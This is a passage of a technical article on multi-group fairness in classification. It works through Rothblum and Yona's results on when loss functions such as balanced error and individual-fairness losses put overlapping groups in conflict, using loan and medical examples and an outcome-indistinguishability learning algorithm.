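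The same reasoning gives an exact rule for any group. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, write the balanced error rate as an average of costs, one for each case. For a group g with base rate $\pi_g$, a case with label probability η(x) contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-\pi_g} \;\text{ if labelled 1}, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{\pi_g} \;\text{ if labelled 0}.$$

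Labelling $x$ as 1 adds no more to the group's average than labelling it 0 when $\pi_g(1-\eta(x)) \le \eta(x)(1-\pi_g)$. The product $\pi_g\eta(x)$ cancels from both sides, leaving $\eta(x) \ge \pi_g$. The classifier that minimises a group's plain average therefore labels a case 1 when its probability of having label 1 is at least the group's base rate. For the error rate, the threshold is 1/2 in every group.

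These costs contain $\pi_g$, which depends on everyone in the group, and that is why Rothblum and Yona class such losses as non-decomposable.

The threshold is well established. *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues) credits it to Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013). Their paper, *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, proved that some simple methods already in use, such as choosing a cutoff from the data, approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the sample grows.

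*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) derives an equivalent rule that is easier to picture: label a case 1 if cases like it are more common among the true 1s than among the true 0s. In the counterexample, the overlap contains all of A's 0s but only a ninth of its 1s, so the rule applied to A labels people in the overlap 0. The overlap contains all of B's 1s but only a ninth of its 0s, so the rule applied to B labels the same people 1.

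A's base rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, so different labels are better for A and B in any shared case with a label probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In general, the better label differs between two groups for the shared cases whose label probabilities lie between their base rates, and in those cases label 0 is better for the group with the higher base rate.

In the loan example, 75% of the under-25s would repay, but only 37.5% of the self-employed would. The 100 applicants who belong to both groups each have a 60% chance of repaying. Suppose the lender approves the under-25 employees and refuses the older self-employed.

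| Decision on the 100 shared applicants | Average of the two rates, under-25s | Average of the two rates, self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Approve | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Under the error rate, approving self-employed applicants under 25 was better for both groups. Under the average of the false positive and false negative rates, refusing them is better for the under-25s, even though most of them would repay. If the benchmark class contains each group's best rule, the best compromise is to approve each of these applicants with probability 6/11, which leaves both groups about 0.055 above their standards.

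### Unequal weights and related measures

A designer might try to remove the conflict by giving the two rates different weights. Let the loss be a times the false positive rate plus b times the false negative rate. Label 1 then costs $a(1-\eta)/(1-\pi)$ and label 0 costs $b\eta/\pi$, so the threshold becomes

$$\eta(x) \ge \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}.$$

Koyejo and colleagues' result for measures that are linear in the numbers of right and wrong labels gives the same formula. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the odds at the threshold are a/b times the odds of the base rate. Changing the weights multiplies every group's threshold odds by the same factor, so groups with different base rates still have different thresholds. With a = 3b, for example, the thresholds in the counterexample move from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.96 and 0.25.

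Blum and Lykouris state that their impossibility result extends to any fixed nontrivial weighting. (Putting all the weight on one rate is trivial, because labelling everyone 0 or everyone 1 brings that rate to zero.) They don't give a separate proof, and their 80/20 population is not a counterexample for every weighting. If a is more than nine times b, both thresholds are above 0.5 and both groups prefer 0 for the overlap. But for any two positive weights, the groups disagree if the overlap is small enough. With 2% of each group shared, for example, the base rates are 0.99 and 0.01, and the groups disagree unless one weight is at least 99 times the other.

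They also say that the result holds if each group's loss is the larger of its two rates. A's false positive rate is p and B's false negative rate is 1 − p, so one of the groups must have a rate of at least 1/2. Each group's own rule keeps both of that group's rates at or below 1/9. With those two rules as the benchmark class, ε\* is 1/2 − 1/9, or 7/18.

The F1 score, another popular measure for rare labels, behaves similarly. It is the harmonic mean of the share of cases labelled 1 that really are 1s and the share of true 1s that the predictor finds. Koyejo and colleagues prove that the best threshold is half the highest attainable F1 score, which usually differs between groups. In the 80/20 population, the thresholds are about 0.47 for A and 0.33 for B. Both are below 0.5, the label probability in the overlap, so both groups' thresholds label the overlap 1. If that probability were 0.4 instead,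 the thresholds would be about 0.48 and 0.29, so A's would label the overlap 0 and B's would label it 1.

By contrast, overlapping groups create no conflict over how to rank people. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with label 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with label 0, with ties counting half. Like balanced accuracy, it is a standard choice when one label is rare. Ushio and colleagues prove that scoring each person by η(x) maximises AUC, whatever the base rate. Since η(x) is the same in every group a person belongs to, the same ranking maximises AUC for all groups.

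The groups therefore differ only in where the threshold should be. One of the algorithms of Koyejo and colleagues first estimates η(x) from half of the data, then uses the other half to choose the threshold. Overlapping groups could share the first step, but the second would give each group its own threshold, so a person in two groups would need two thresholds.

### Corrections that undo each other

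Prepend, the method that repairs a decision list one group at a time, never finishes on the 80/20 population. Suppose that A's rule also correctly labels members of B who are not in A, and that B's rule also correctly labels members of A who are not in B. The two rules then do equally well on the whole population, so the list may start with either, and here it starts with A's.

| Newest instruction | Label on the overlap | A's loss | B's loss |
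|---|---|---|---|
| Use A's rule for everyone | 0 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| If in B, use B's rule | 1 | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| If in A, use A's rule | 0 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| If in B, use B's rule | 1 | 1/2 | 1/18 |

Each correction brings one group down to its standard and pushes the other group 4/9 above its own, so with any tolerance up to 4/9 there is always another correction to make. The list keeps growing, but only its two newest instructions have any effect.

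When the loss was the error rate, every correction reduced the number of mistakes in the whole population. Here that number stays at 100, and the sum of the two groups' losses stays at 5/9.

Prepend can cycle forever even when the guarantee is achievable. With a tolerance of 0.3, tossing a coin for each person who belongs to both groups would satisfy the guarantee, since it leaves each group only 2/9 above its standard. Prepend never produces this solution because each correction applies one benchmark rule to a whole group, so the overlap always gets all 0s or all 1s.

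### When the conflict vanishes

If two groups have the same base rate, their thresholds are the same, so the same label is best for both in every shared case. The loss is still not decomposable in general, but a false positive has the same weight relative to a false negative in both groups. A difference in group size only scales both weights by the same factor.

The conflict also disappears if the features determine the labels. Every label probability is then 0 or 1, so none lies strictly between two base rates, and a predictor that gives everyone the true label has false positive and false negative rates of zero in every group. Blum and Lykouris therefore limit their claim to settings where every predictor makes errors.

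It is enough that no shared case falls between the thresholds, even if the features leave some labels uncertain. Suppose the designer of the 80/20 predictor obtains a new feature that splits the overlap into two halves, one more likely to have label 1 than the other. The results below assume that the benchmark class includes the best rule for each group given the new feature.

| Label probabilities in the two halves of the overlap | Smallest attainable excess |
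|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2/9 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1/18 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 |

In the middle row, the best labelling for A still gives 0 to everyone in the overlap, because 0.8 is below A's threshold of 0.9, and the best labelling for B still gives 1 to everyone there. But the compromise of labelling the likelier half 1 and the other half 0 is much less harmful to each group than before. It makes 20 false positives among A's 100 true 0s and 20 false negatives among its 900 true 1s, so the average of the two rates is 1/9, and B's average is the same. In the last row, this labelling is best for both groups, although 5% of the shared members still get the wrong label. Better information about the shared members can therefore end a conflict well before it removes all uncertainty about their true labels.

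A weak benchmark class can also hide the conflict. In the loan example, the original class contained only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". Each has one error rate of 0 and the other of 1, so the average of the two is 1/2 on any group. The lender meets this weak standard for both groups whether it approves or refuses the shared applicants, even though the groups still want opposite decisions about them.

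Groups can conflict even when one is nested inside another, although nesting helped under the error rate. A lender might add the whole population as a group, as Blum and Lykouris suggest for designers who also care about overall performance. In the loan example, 87.6% of all applicants would repay. The 300 under-25 employees have a repayment probability of 0.8, which is below that base rate but above the under-25s' own rate of 0.75. Refusing them therefore lowers the average for the whole population, while approving them lowers the average for the under-25s. The resulting ε\* is only about 0.01, because 300 people make little difference to the rates for 10,000.

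### Group scores in medical studies

Researchers now often report balanced measures separately for overlapping groups. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* does so by sex, race and age, so a patient may count towards three scores. One of its measures is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of true 1s found) and specificity (the share of true 0s correctly labelled). This measure would not avoid the conflict in the 80/20 population. Each group scores 0.94 under its own rule, but an even split of the overlap lowers both scores to 0.69.

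A single case can affect one group's score much more than another's. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, tested a classifier on smartphone photographs of four kinds of skin lesion. With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the share of cases the classifier gets right in each class, averaged over the classes. Among the age groups, patients under 40 had the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest balanced accuracy. Of their 209 images, 159 showed ordinary moles and two showed melanomas. Missing one of those melanomas lowers the share found in this group by 50 percentage points. If the patient is a woman, the same miss lowers the share found among women by less than four points, because the images from women include 28 melanomas. The rate for patients under 40 is also unreliable because it is based on only two cases.

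Shakir and colleagues use the scores only to describe how the classifier performs, which cannot create conflict between groups. Conflict becomes possible when a developer treats every group's score as a target. For example, giving each group its own cutoff is a natural way to raise balanced accuracy when the groups don't overlap, but in the 80/20 population, each person in both groups would have two cutoffs, 0.9 and 0.1.

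The alternative is to decide openly how bad each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths among hospital patients, concludes that choosing a model to deploy requires a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit weights for false negatives and false positives. If the weights are the same for everyone, the loss is decomposable and the groups cannot conflict. Suppose a hospital judged a missed case nine times as serious as a false alarm. The best threshold would then be 0.1 in every group, and in the 80/20 population the whole overlap would get label 1. A's balanced error rate would rise to 1/2, but no other labelling would be better for A under the hospital's weights.

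## Treating similar people alike while staying accurate

Groups can conflict even under a loss that can be estimated reliably in every population from a fixed number of labelled cases. The 80/20 population didn't show this, because its conflict arose under the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which no fixed number of cases is enough to estimate reliably in every population. Rothblum and Yona show it with a second counterexample, whose loss rewards a predictor for being accurate and for giving similar people the same label.

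### One true 0 in a large population

A loss has the uniform convergence property if, given a large enough sample from any population, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H has a loss on the sample within ε of its loss on the population. The sample size needed may depend on ε, δ and the number of rules, but not on the population.

The error rate has this property. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, shows that it is enough to have

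$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. For 100 rules, with ε and δ both 0.05, that is 1,659 cases, whether the population has a thousand members or a billion.

A sample can give a badly wrong estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose there are n equally likely cases, of which exactly one, x′, has label 0. The rule "label everyone 1" has a true false positive rate of 1, because it mislabels the only true 0. But a sample that misses x′ contains no false positives, so Rothblum and Yona take the estimated rate to be 0, which is the largest possible error. Choosing another default value for samples without true 0s would not help. The rules "label everyone 1" and "label everyone 0" have true rates of 1 and 0, so any single value is wrong by at least 1/2 for one of them.

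The chance that m random draws all miss x′ is $(1-1/n)^m$, and keeping it below δ takes about n ln(1/δ) draws. With δ at 0.05, that is about 3,000 draws when n is a thousand and about 3 million when n is a million, so no single sample size works for every n. (The published proof swaps the labels, giving 1 to x′ and 0 to everyone else, but the argument works only with the labels used here.) The average of the two rates has the same problem. The rule's false negative rate is 0 in both the sample and the population, so the estimated average is 0 when the true average is 1/2.

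The precision of the estimate depends on how many true 0s the sample contains. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind, in which the error in estimating the probability of A given B depends on the number of sample points in B. A designer could therefore use a fixed sample size again by considering only populations where each label makes up at least 10% of every group. But the 80/20 population meets that condition and its groups still conflict, which is a reason to doubt that poor estimates cause the conflict.

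### Individual fairness

The loss in the second counterexample comes from a different tradition. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should be treated similarly. They were dissatisfied with rules that only compare group averages, because a firm can follow such a rule by inviting the right number of minority candidates to interview, yet choose unqualified ones.

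Their condition, individual fairness, needs a metric: a function d(x, x′) that gives the distance between two people for the purposes of the task. Here it runs from 0 (alike) to 1 (completely different). If h(x) is the probability that the predictor gives label 1 to a person with features x, the condition is

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le d(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair.}$$

No sample can confirm that this holds for every pair, since a predictor might mistreat a small set of people who are all missing from the sample. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore measure the share of randomly drawn pairs that violate the condition by more than a small allowance. The pairs in a sample are not independent, because each person belongs to many of them, but splitting the sample into disjoint pairs, with each person in only one, gives pairs that are independent.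 For fixed labels and a finite class of rules, Hoeffding's inequality then applies to these disjoint pairs. Twice as many cases as before (3,318 in the example above) give the same precision. Because the measure is an average, it may miss the mistreatment of one person or of a very small group.

Individual fairness is not much use alone. As Räz (2022) discusses in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, a college that rejects every applicant satisfies it perfectly. In their 2021 paper, Rothblum and Yona combine it with accuracy:

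$$L_g(h) = a\,\Pr\big[h(x)\neq h(x') \text{ and } d(x,x')=0\big] + b\,\Pr\big[h(x)\neq y\big].$$

Here x and x′ are two independent draws from group g, and a and b are positive weights. The metric takes only the values 0 and 1, so two people are either alike or completely different. Both parts of the loss have uniform convergence, and so does their weighted sum. The loss also meets Rothblum and Yona's other requirement for a reasonable loss, that one prediction is best for a single case considered alone. Their theorem on compatible losses uses this requirement too.

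### Three cases and two groups

Their Proposition 3.1 states that a loss can meet both requirements and still put groups in conflict. The proof uses a population with only three kinds of case.

| Case | Share of population | True label | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_S$ | 0.8 | 0 | S only |
| $x_{ST}$ | 0.1 | 1 | S and T |
| $x_T$ | 0.1 | 1 | T only |

Under the metric, $x_S$ and $x_{ST}$ are alike, and any other two distinct cases are completely different. The benchmark class contains "label everyone 0" and "label everyone 1".

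Within S, $x_S$ makes up 8/9 of the members and $x_{ST}$ makes up 1/9. Two random members are therefore one of each kind with probability 2 × 8/9 × 1/9 = 16/81. If $x_S$ and $x_{ST}$ get different labels, this probability is the similarity violation. The last column uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

| Label of $x_S$ | Label of $x_{ST}$ | Violation | Error rate | Loss on S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
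| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | b/9 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8/9 | 8b/9 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 1 | 16/81 | 0 | 16a/81 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0 | 16/81 | 1 | 16a/81 + b | 0.278 |

T consists of equal numbers of $x_T$ and $x_{ST}$. These two do not count as alike, so only errors contribute to T's loss.

| Label of $x_T$ | Label of $x_{ST}$ | Loss on T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | b/2 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | b/2 | 0.05 |
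| 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |

The best benchmark rule for S is "label everyone 0", with a loss of b/9, and the best for T is "label everyone 1", with a loss of 0. A single predictor has to choose one label for $x_{ST}$. If that label is 1, S's loss is lowest when $x_S$ is also labeled 1, but it is still 7b/9, or 0.078, above S's standard. If the label is 0, S's loss can meet its standard, but T's loss is at least b/2, or 0.05, above its own. Among predictors with fixed 0/1 labels, ε\* is therefore 0.05.

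The paper leaves the weight b out of T's second-best loss, giving it as 1/2. It therefore concludes that no classifier can meet a tolerance below the smaller of 7b/9 and 1/2, which is 0.078 with these weights. But labelling $x_T$ 1 and the other two cases 0 meets a tolerance of 0.06. The correct limit is b/2, so the paper overstates the conflict, though the proposition still holds.

Randomising reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose the predictor always gives $x_T$ label 1, and gives $x_S$ and $x_{ST}$ the same probability p of label 1, which satisfies the condition of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues. S is then 7bp/9 above its standard, and T is b(1 − p)/2 above its own. These gaps are equal at p = 9/23, where each is 7b/23, or about 0.03.

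### Why the shared case gets the wrong label in S

The true label of $x_{ST}$ is 1, but S does best when $x_{ST}$ gets 0. This is because S also contains $x_S$, which has label 0, is eight times as common, and is identical to $x_{ST}$ under the metric. When the penalty for treating the two differently is large, S does best if all its members get the same label, and 0 is wrong less often than 1. T contains nobody of type $x_S$. Since a group's loss can depend only on its own members, T's loss is affected by the true label of $x_{ST}$ but not by its resemblance to $x_S$.

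In the 80/20 population, members outside the overlap also determined which label was better inside it, but through the group's base rate. That conflict disappeared when the features determined every label. The conflict here remains even though the features determine every label. A predictor that makes no mistakes exists, but its loss on S is 0.178, which is worse than that of either constant rule.

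The sizes of the cases also matter. If $x_{ST}$ made up more than half of S, label 1 would be the better single label for S, and labeling everyone 1 would satisfy both groups.

### How much depends on the similarity weight

Rothblum and Yona assume that a is much larger than b, but a conflict requires only that S does better with all 0s than with the true labels. This happens when 16a/81 > b/9, or a > 9b/16. If the weights add up to 1, a needs to be above 0.36, so the conflict doesn't depend on putting 90% of the weight on similarity, which few designers would do. The stronger assumption only ensures that S's second-best labelling is all 1s.

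| a | b | Least excess on S if $x_{ST}$ gets 1 | Least excess on T if $x_{ST}$ gets 0 | ε\* for fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.019 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.250 | 0.043 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The conflict is largest when a is about 0.76. Putting more weight than that on similarity makes the conflict smaller, because T's loss consists entirely of errors, which then count for less.

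### A metric at odds with the labels

The choice of metric, which determines who counts as alike, matters more. If only people with the same true label counted as alike, giving everyone their true label would cause no violations or errors, so the loss would be 0 on every group. When labels are uncertain, there is still no conflict as long as people who count as alike have the same more likely label, because giving everyone their more likely label minimises both parts of the loss in every group.

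A critic could therefore say that the example only shows what happens with a bad metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues wanted the metric to express the truth about who is similar, or society's best approximation to it. By that standard, treating someone whose outcome is certain to be 0 as identical to someone whose outcome is certain to be 1 seems plainly mistaken. Rothblum and Yona used a similar device in their 2018 paper. They gave every person a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label, so that any perfectly fair predictor has an error rate of 1/2. They conceded that such metrics are "arguably contrived".

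But a metric may differ from the labels for good reasons. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues expected that a regulator would often impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also discuss adjusting it so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of another group, because existing measures may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct", which people can reasonably understand in different ways. Even if people agree on what similarity means, someone has to find a metric for it. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe this as a barrier to using individual fairness. They propose learning the metric from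 answers to questions such as whether person i is more similar to j or to k, but these answers may not agree with the labels.

The loan example shows how an ordinary policy can cause the conflict. Suppose a regulator decides that age must not affect lending, so applicants with the same employment status count as alike. As before, a lender that aimed only for accuracy would approve self-employed applicants under 25 and refuse older ones. Since a quarter of the self-employed are under 25, the lender would treat 37.5% of random pairs of self-employed applicants unequally (2 × 1/4 × 3/4). With a and b both 1/2, and with all under-25 employees approved, the losses are as follows.

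| Decision on the self-employed | Loss on the self-employed | Loss on the under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0.1875 | 0.150 |
| Approve only the under-25s | 0.3500 | 0.125 |
| Approve all | 0.3125 | 0.125 |

The benchmark rules "refuse everyone" and "approve everyone" set standards of 0.1875 for the self-employed and 0.125 for the under-25s. No row meets both standards. The best fixed choice is to refuse all the self-employed, which leaves the under-25s 0.025 above their standard. The weight on similarity hardly matters here, because the groups conflict whenever a is more than 2/15 of b.

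The proposition doesn't depend on a realistic metric. A loss is compatible only if the guarantee can be met for every population, benchmark class and collection of groups, so one failure is enough, however artificial. Choosing the metric more carefully doesn't avoid the problem, because a metric fixed in advance can't be guaranteed to fit every population. For any two different cases that the metric counts as alike, some population creates a conflict. Suppose the first case always has label 0 and the second has label 1 with probability just over 1/2. Suppose also that one group contains both cases, with the second in the minority, and another group contains only the second. In the larger group, labelling the second case 1 gains almost nothing in accuracy and adds a similarity violation, so 0 is the better label for it there. In its own group, 1 is better. The excess loss may be tiny, but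 it is above zero for any positive a. With a metric of 0s and 1s, the only way to rule out conflict in every population is to count no two different cases as alike, which reduces the loss to b times the error rate.

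## Which loss functions can never put two groups in conflict

In both counterexamples, the best label for a person in both groups depended on who else was in the group. It depended on the base rate in one counterexample and on people who counted as alike in the other. Rothblum and Yona prove that a loss never puts groups in conflict if the best label doesn't depend on the rest of the group. They also prove, with one qualification, that every other loss sometimes does.

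A loss is compatible if, for every population, benchmark class, collection of groups and ε > 0, some predictor meets the multi-group guarantee. An incompatible loss may still cause no trouble in a particular problem. For example, a hospital can safely use the average of the two error rates if its groups are disjoint or have the same base rate. Compatibility matters most when someone must choose a loss before knowing which groups will need the guarantee.

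### Best predictions that ignore the rest of the group

A loss is f-proper if the best prediction for a case depends only on its features and its own label probability. More exactly, there must be a fixed function f such that the predictor

$$h(x) = f(x, \eta(x))$$

has the lowest attainable loss on every population. The function can treat two cases with the same label probability differently, but it cannot use the base rate, the size of the group or the presence of anyone else. The name extends an older term: a loss is "proper" if the best forecast is the label probability itself, so that f(x, v) = v.

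Squared error is proper in this older sense. For the error rate, f gives label 1 when v is at least 1/2 and label 0 otherwise. Every decomposable loss is f-proper as long as each case has a best prediction, because a case's expected penalty depends only on its features, its label probability and the prediction.

An f-proper loss is compatible. To prove this, we can treat any group g as a population in its own right. As before, a case has the same label probability η(x) within g as in the whole population, so the predictor f(x, η(x)) is the best possible on g. So no benchmark rule beats it on any group, and ε\* is zero or less. Unlike the earlier proof for the error rate, this one does not use a sum, so it also covers losses that are not averages of separate penalties.

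### Calibration, and other losses that are not averages

Rothblum and Yona point out that calibration loss is compatible even though, like the losses in the two counterexamples, it is not decomposable. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the cases that receive forecast v, a share v has label 1. A calibration loss measures the gap between v and the actual share with label 1, averaged over the cases. Forecasting η(x) brings this gap to zero in every group, so the loss is f-proper with f(x, v) = v.

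A small example shows why the loss is not decomposable. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common and have label probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a predictor forecasts 0.5 for both. On either kind alone, the gap is 0.3. On the two together it is zero, because half of all the cases have label 1. If the loss were an average of separate penalties, it would still be 0.3. (Forecasts of variances are harder to calibrate, because the variance of a mixed group is not the average of the variances of its parts.)

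AUC, which measures ranking, is another exception. It compares pairs of people, but ranking by η(x) is best in every group, so one minus AUC is still f-proper.

### Single cases as groups

To prove the converse, Rothblum and Yona also assume that the loss is unambiguous, meaning that in any population with only one kind of case, exactly one prediction has the lowest loss. Squared error is unambiguous because the best forecast is always η(x). The error rate meets this condition except when the label probability is exactly 1/2, because both labels are then wrong equally often.

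The theorem says that a loss which is unambiguous and compatible must be f-proper. The proof shows that an unambiguous loss that is not f-proper produces a conflict:

1. Let f(x, v) be the single best prediction for a population that contains only x, with label probability v.
2. If the loss is not f-proper, there is a population on which the predictor h(x) = f(x, η(x)) is not the best. Some other predictor h′ has a lower loss there.
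3. Make each kind of case in this population a group of its own, and add the whole population as one more group. Put h and h′ in the benchmark class.
4. In each single-case group, only the prediction of h meets the standard. A predictor that meets all these standards must therefore be identical to h, and h has a higher loss than h′ on the whole population.

Suppose the loss is a weighted average of the error rates, 0.6 times the false positive rate plus 0.4 times the false negative rate. The population has two equally common kinds of case, $x_1$ with label probability 0.9 and $x_2$ with label probability 0.1.

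In the group that contains only $x_1$, predicting label 1 gives a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0, for a loss of 0.6. Predicting label 0 gives the reverse, for a loss of 0.4. Label 0 is therefore the better prediction even though nine in ten of these people have label 1, because neither rate depends on how common each label is. The calculation for $x_2$ is identical.

| Predictor | Loss on $x_1$ alone | Loss on $x_2$ alone | Loss on everyone |
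|---|---|---|---|
| Label both 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Label $x_1$ 1 and $x_2$ 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Label $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Label both 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two predictors set standards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and no row meets all three. The best compromise gives $x_1$ label 1 with probability 0.6 and always gives $x_2$ label 0, with an excess of 0.12. The same construction works for any two unequal positive weights if the label probabilities are closer to 0 and 1.

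It fails when the weights are equal, because each single-case group then has a loss of 1/2 whatever its label, and so the predictor in the second row meets every standard. Rothblum and Yona state that an average of the two rates is unambiguous, but the equally weighted average is not, so their theorem does not apply to it. The evidence that this average is incompatible comes from the 80/20 population, where the conflicting groups are large.

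The similarity-plus-accuracy loss falls under the theorem. A group with only one kind of case has no pairs to treat differently, so the best prediction is the more likely label. In the three-case counterexample, predicting the more likely label for each case gives everyone their true label, which results in a higher loss for group S than labelling all its members 0. The two labels tie when the label probability is 1/2, but no case in the counterexample has that probability.

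| Loss | Unambiguous | f-proper | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rate | Except at label probability 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One minus AUC | No | Yes | Yes |
| False positive and false negative rates, unequal weights | Yes | No | No |
| False positive and false negative rates, equal weights | No | No | No |
| Similarity plus error rate | Except at label probability 1/2 | No | No |

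When the predictor outputs forecasts, the fourth step of the proof also requires that tiny changes in the forecasts change the loss only slightly, which the published proof does not mention. The step needs this condition because a positive ε still allows tiny departures from h. The condition is unnecessary if the predictor outputs only 0s and 1s and there are finitely many kinds of case. Any departure from h then raises some single-case loss by a fixed amount, so a small enough ε rules it out.

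Without that condition the theorem can fail. Suppose the loss on a single-case group is the squared distance between the forecast and the label probability η(x). On any larger group, the loss is 1 if every forecast equals η(x) and 0 otherwise. A predictor whose forecasts all differ very slightly from η(x) is within ε of the best on every group, so the loss is compatible. It is also unambiguous but not f-proper. No one would use such a loss, and this exception does not affect any row of the table.

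### Losses with ties

For ambiguous losses, only one direction of the result holds. An f-proper loss is still compatible, but a compatible loss need not be f-proper.

A loss can be compatible without being f-proper. Suppose only two kinds of case, $x_1$ and $x_2$, ever occur, and the loss is 0 on any group that contains just one of them. On a group that contains both, the best labelling is 1 for both kinds if $x_1$ is more common than $x_2$, and 0 for both otherwise. The best labelling has a loss of 0 and any other has a loss of 1. This loss is compatible because only the whole population can contain both kinds, so a predictor that uses the best labels there has a loss of 0 on every group. It is not f-proper because a change in how common $x_1$ is can reverse the best labels without changing the features or label probability of either kind.

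Rothblum and Yona therefore call their characterisation partial. They consider unambiguity a very natural assumption and say that every loss they care about in practice satisfies it. The plain average of the two error rates is an awkward exception because many researchers use it.

### From existence to learning

A compatible loss guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, but the proof builds it from η(x), which a designer rarely knows. Rothblum and Yona's second theorem shows that an algorithm can learn a predictor that meets the guarantee if the compatible loss is also unambiguous and has uniform convergence (a fixed number of labelled cases is enough to estimate it reliably in any population). The number of cases the algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the numbers of groups and rules. It also depends on the tolerance ε, the failure probability δ and the share γ of the population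 in the smallest group that the guarantee covers.

The algorithm relies on a framework inspired by cryptography, from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020). Any forecast can be used to simulate outcomes. If the forecast for a patient is 0.7, the simulated outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher is an algorithm that examines cases with their outcomes and either accepts or rejects. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher in a chosen collection accepts about as often with real outcomes as with simulated ones.

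Dwork and colleagues compare a distinguisher to a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival. The board might have one of four levels of access: it could see only patients and outcomes, also see the forecasts for those patients, request forecasts for other patients, or read the forecasting program's code. Rothblum and Yona use the second level and let each distinguisher examine many cases at once.

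Forecasts can pass every test without being close to the true probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no distinguisher in the collection can tell the halves apart. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone then passes, although it is wrong by 0.5 for every patient. The approach can therefore succeed where estimating η(x) is infeasible.

### What the distinguishers test

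Rothblum and Yona construct one distinguisher for each pair of a group g and a benchmark rule h. It receives a sample of cases with their features, outcomes and forecasts $\tilde p(x)$, and discards everyone outside g. It then converts each forecast into a prediction $f(x, \tilde p(x))$ and compares the loss of these predictions with the loss of h on the same cases. It accepts if

$$L_{\text{sample}}\big(f(\tilde p)\big) < L_{\text{sample}}(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

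When outcomes are simulated, the forecasts are the true label probabilities by construction. Because the loss is f-proper, $f(\tilde p)$ is then the best possible predictor on g, so it is no worse than h. Uniform convergence keeps each sample loss within ε/4 of its population loss, so the distinguisher almost always accepts.

If the forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, the distinguisher must also usually accept with real outcomes. The real sample losses are within ε/4 of the real population losses too, so

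$$L_g\big(f(\tilde p)\big) \le L_g(h) + \varepsilon.$$

This holds for every pair of group and rule, which is the multi-group guarantee. The comparison is certain to hold in the simulated world, and the argument transfers it to the real one. The argument fails if the loss is not f-proper, because h might then be better than $f(\tilde p)$ even with simulated outcomes.

Dwork and colleagues' general method for finding such forecasts starts with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone. If some distinguisher accepts noticeably more often with one kind of outcome than with the other, the method shifts the forecasts to reduce the difference and checks again. If the acceptance rates are allowed to differ by τ, the method needs at most about 1/τ² rounds. In the basic version, where each distinguisher examines one case, each round takes a fresh sample of order log(N/δ)/τ², where N is the number of distinguishers.

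The logarithm appears because the chance of badly misjudging any one distinguisher falls exponentially as the sample grows. N is the number of groups times the number of rules. With a thousand groups and a thousand rules, N is a million and its natural logarithm is 13.8. With a million groups and the same thousand rules, the logarithm rises only to 20.7.

### How much data this takes

The dependence on the other quantities is much less favourable. The May 2021 version of Rothblum and Yona's paper gives a requirement of order

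$$\frac{m \log(|H||G|/\varepsilon)}{\delta^4\gamma},$$

where m is the number of cases needed to learn from H in a single population, typically of order 1/ε². Tosh and Hsu quote a later version with m⁴ in place of m, which is how they arrive at 1/ε⁸. A fourth power is what one would expect from the general argument of Dwork and colleagues for distinguishers that examine k cases. It divides the permitted difference by k, and the number of cases grows with the fourth power of the inverse of that difference.

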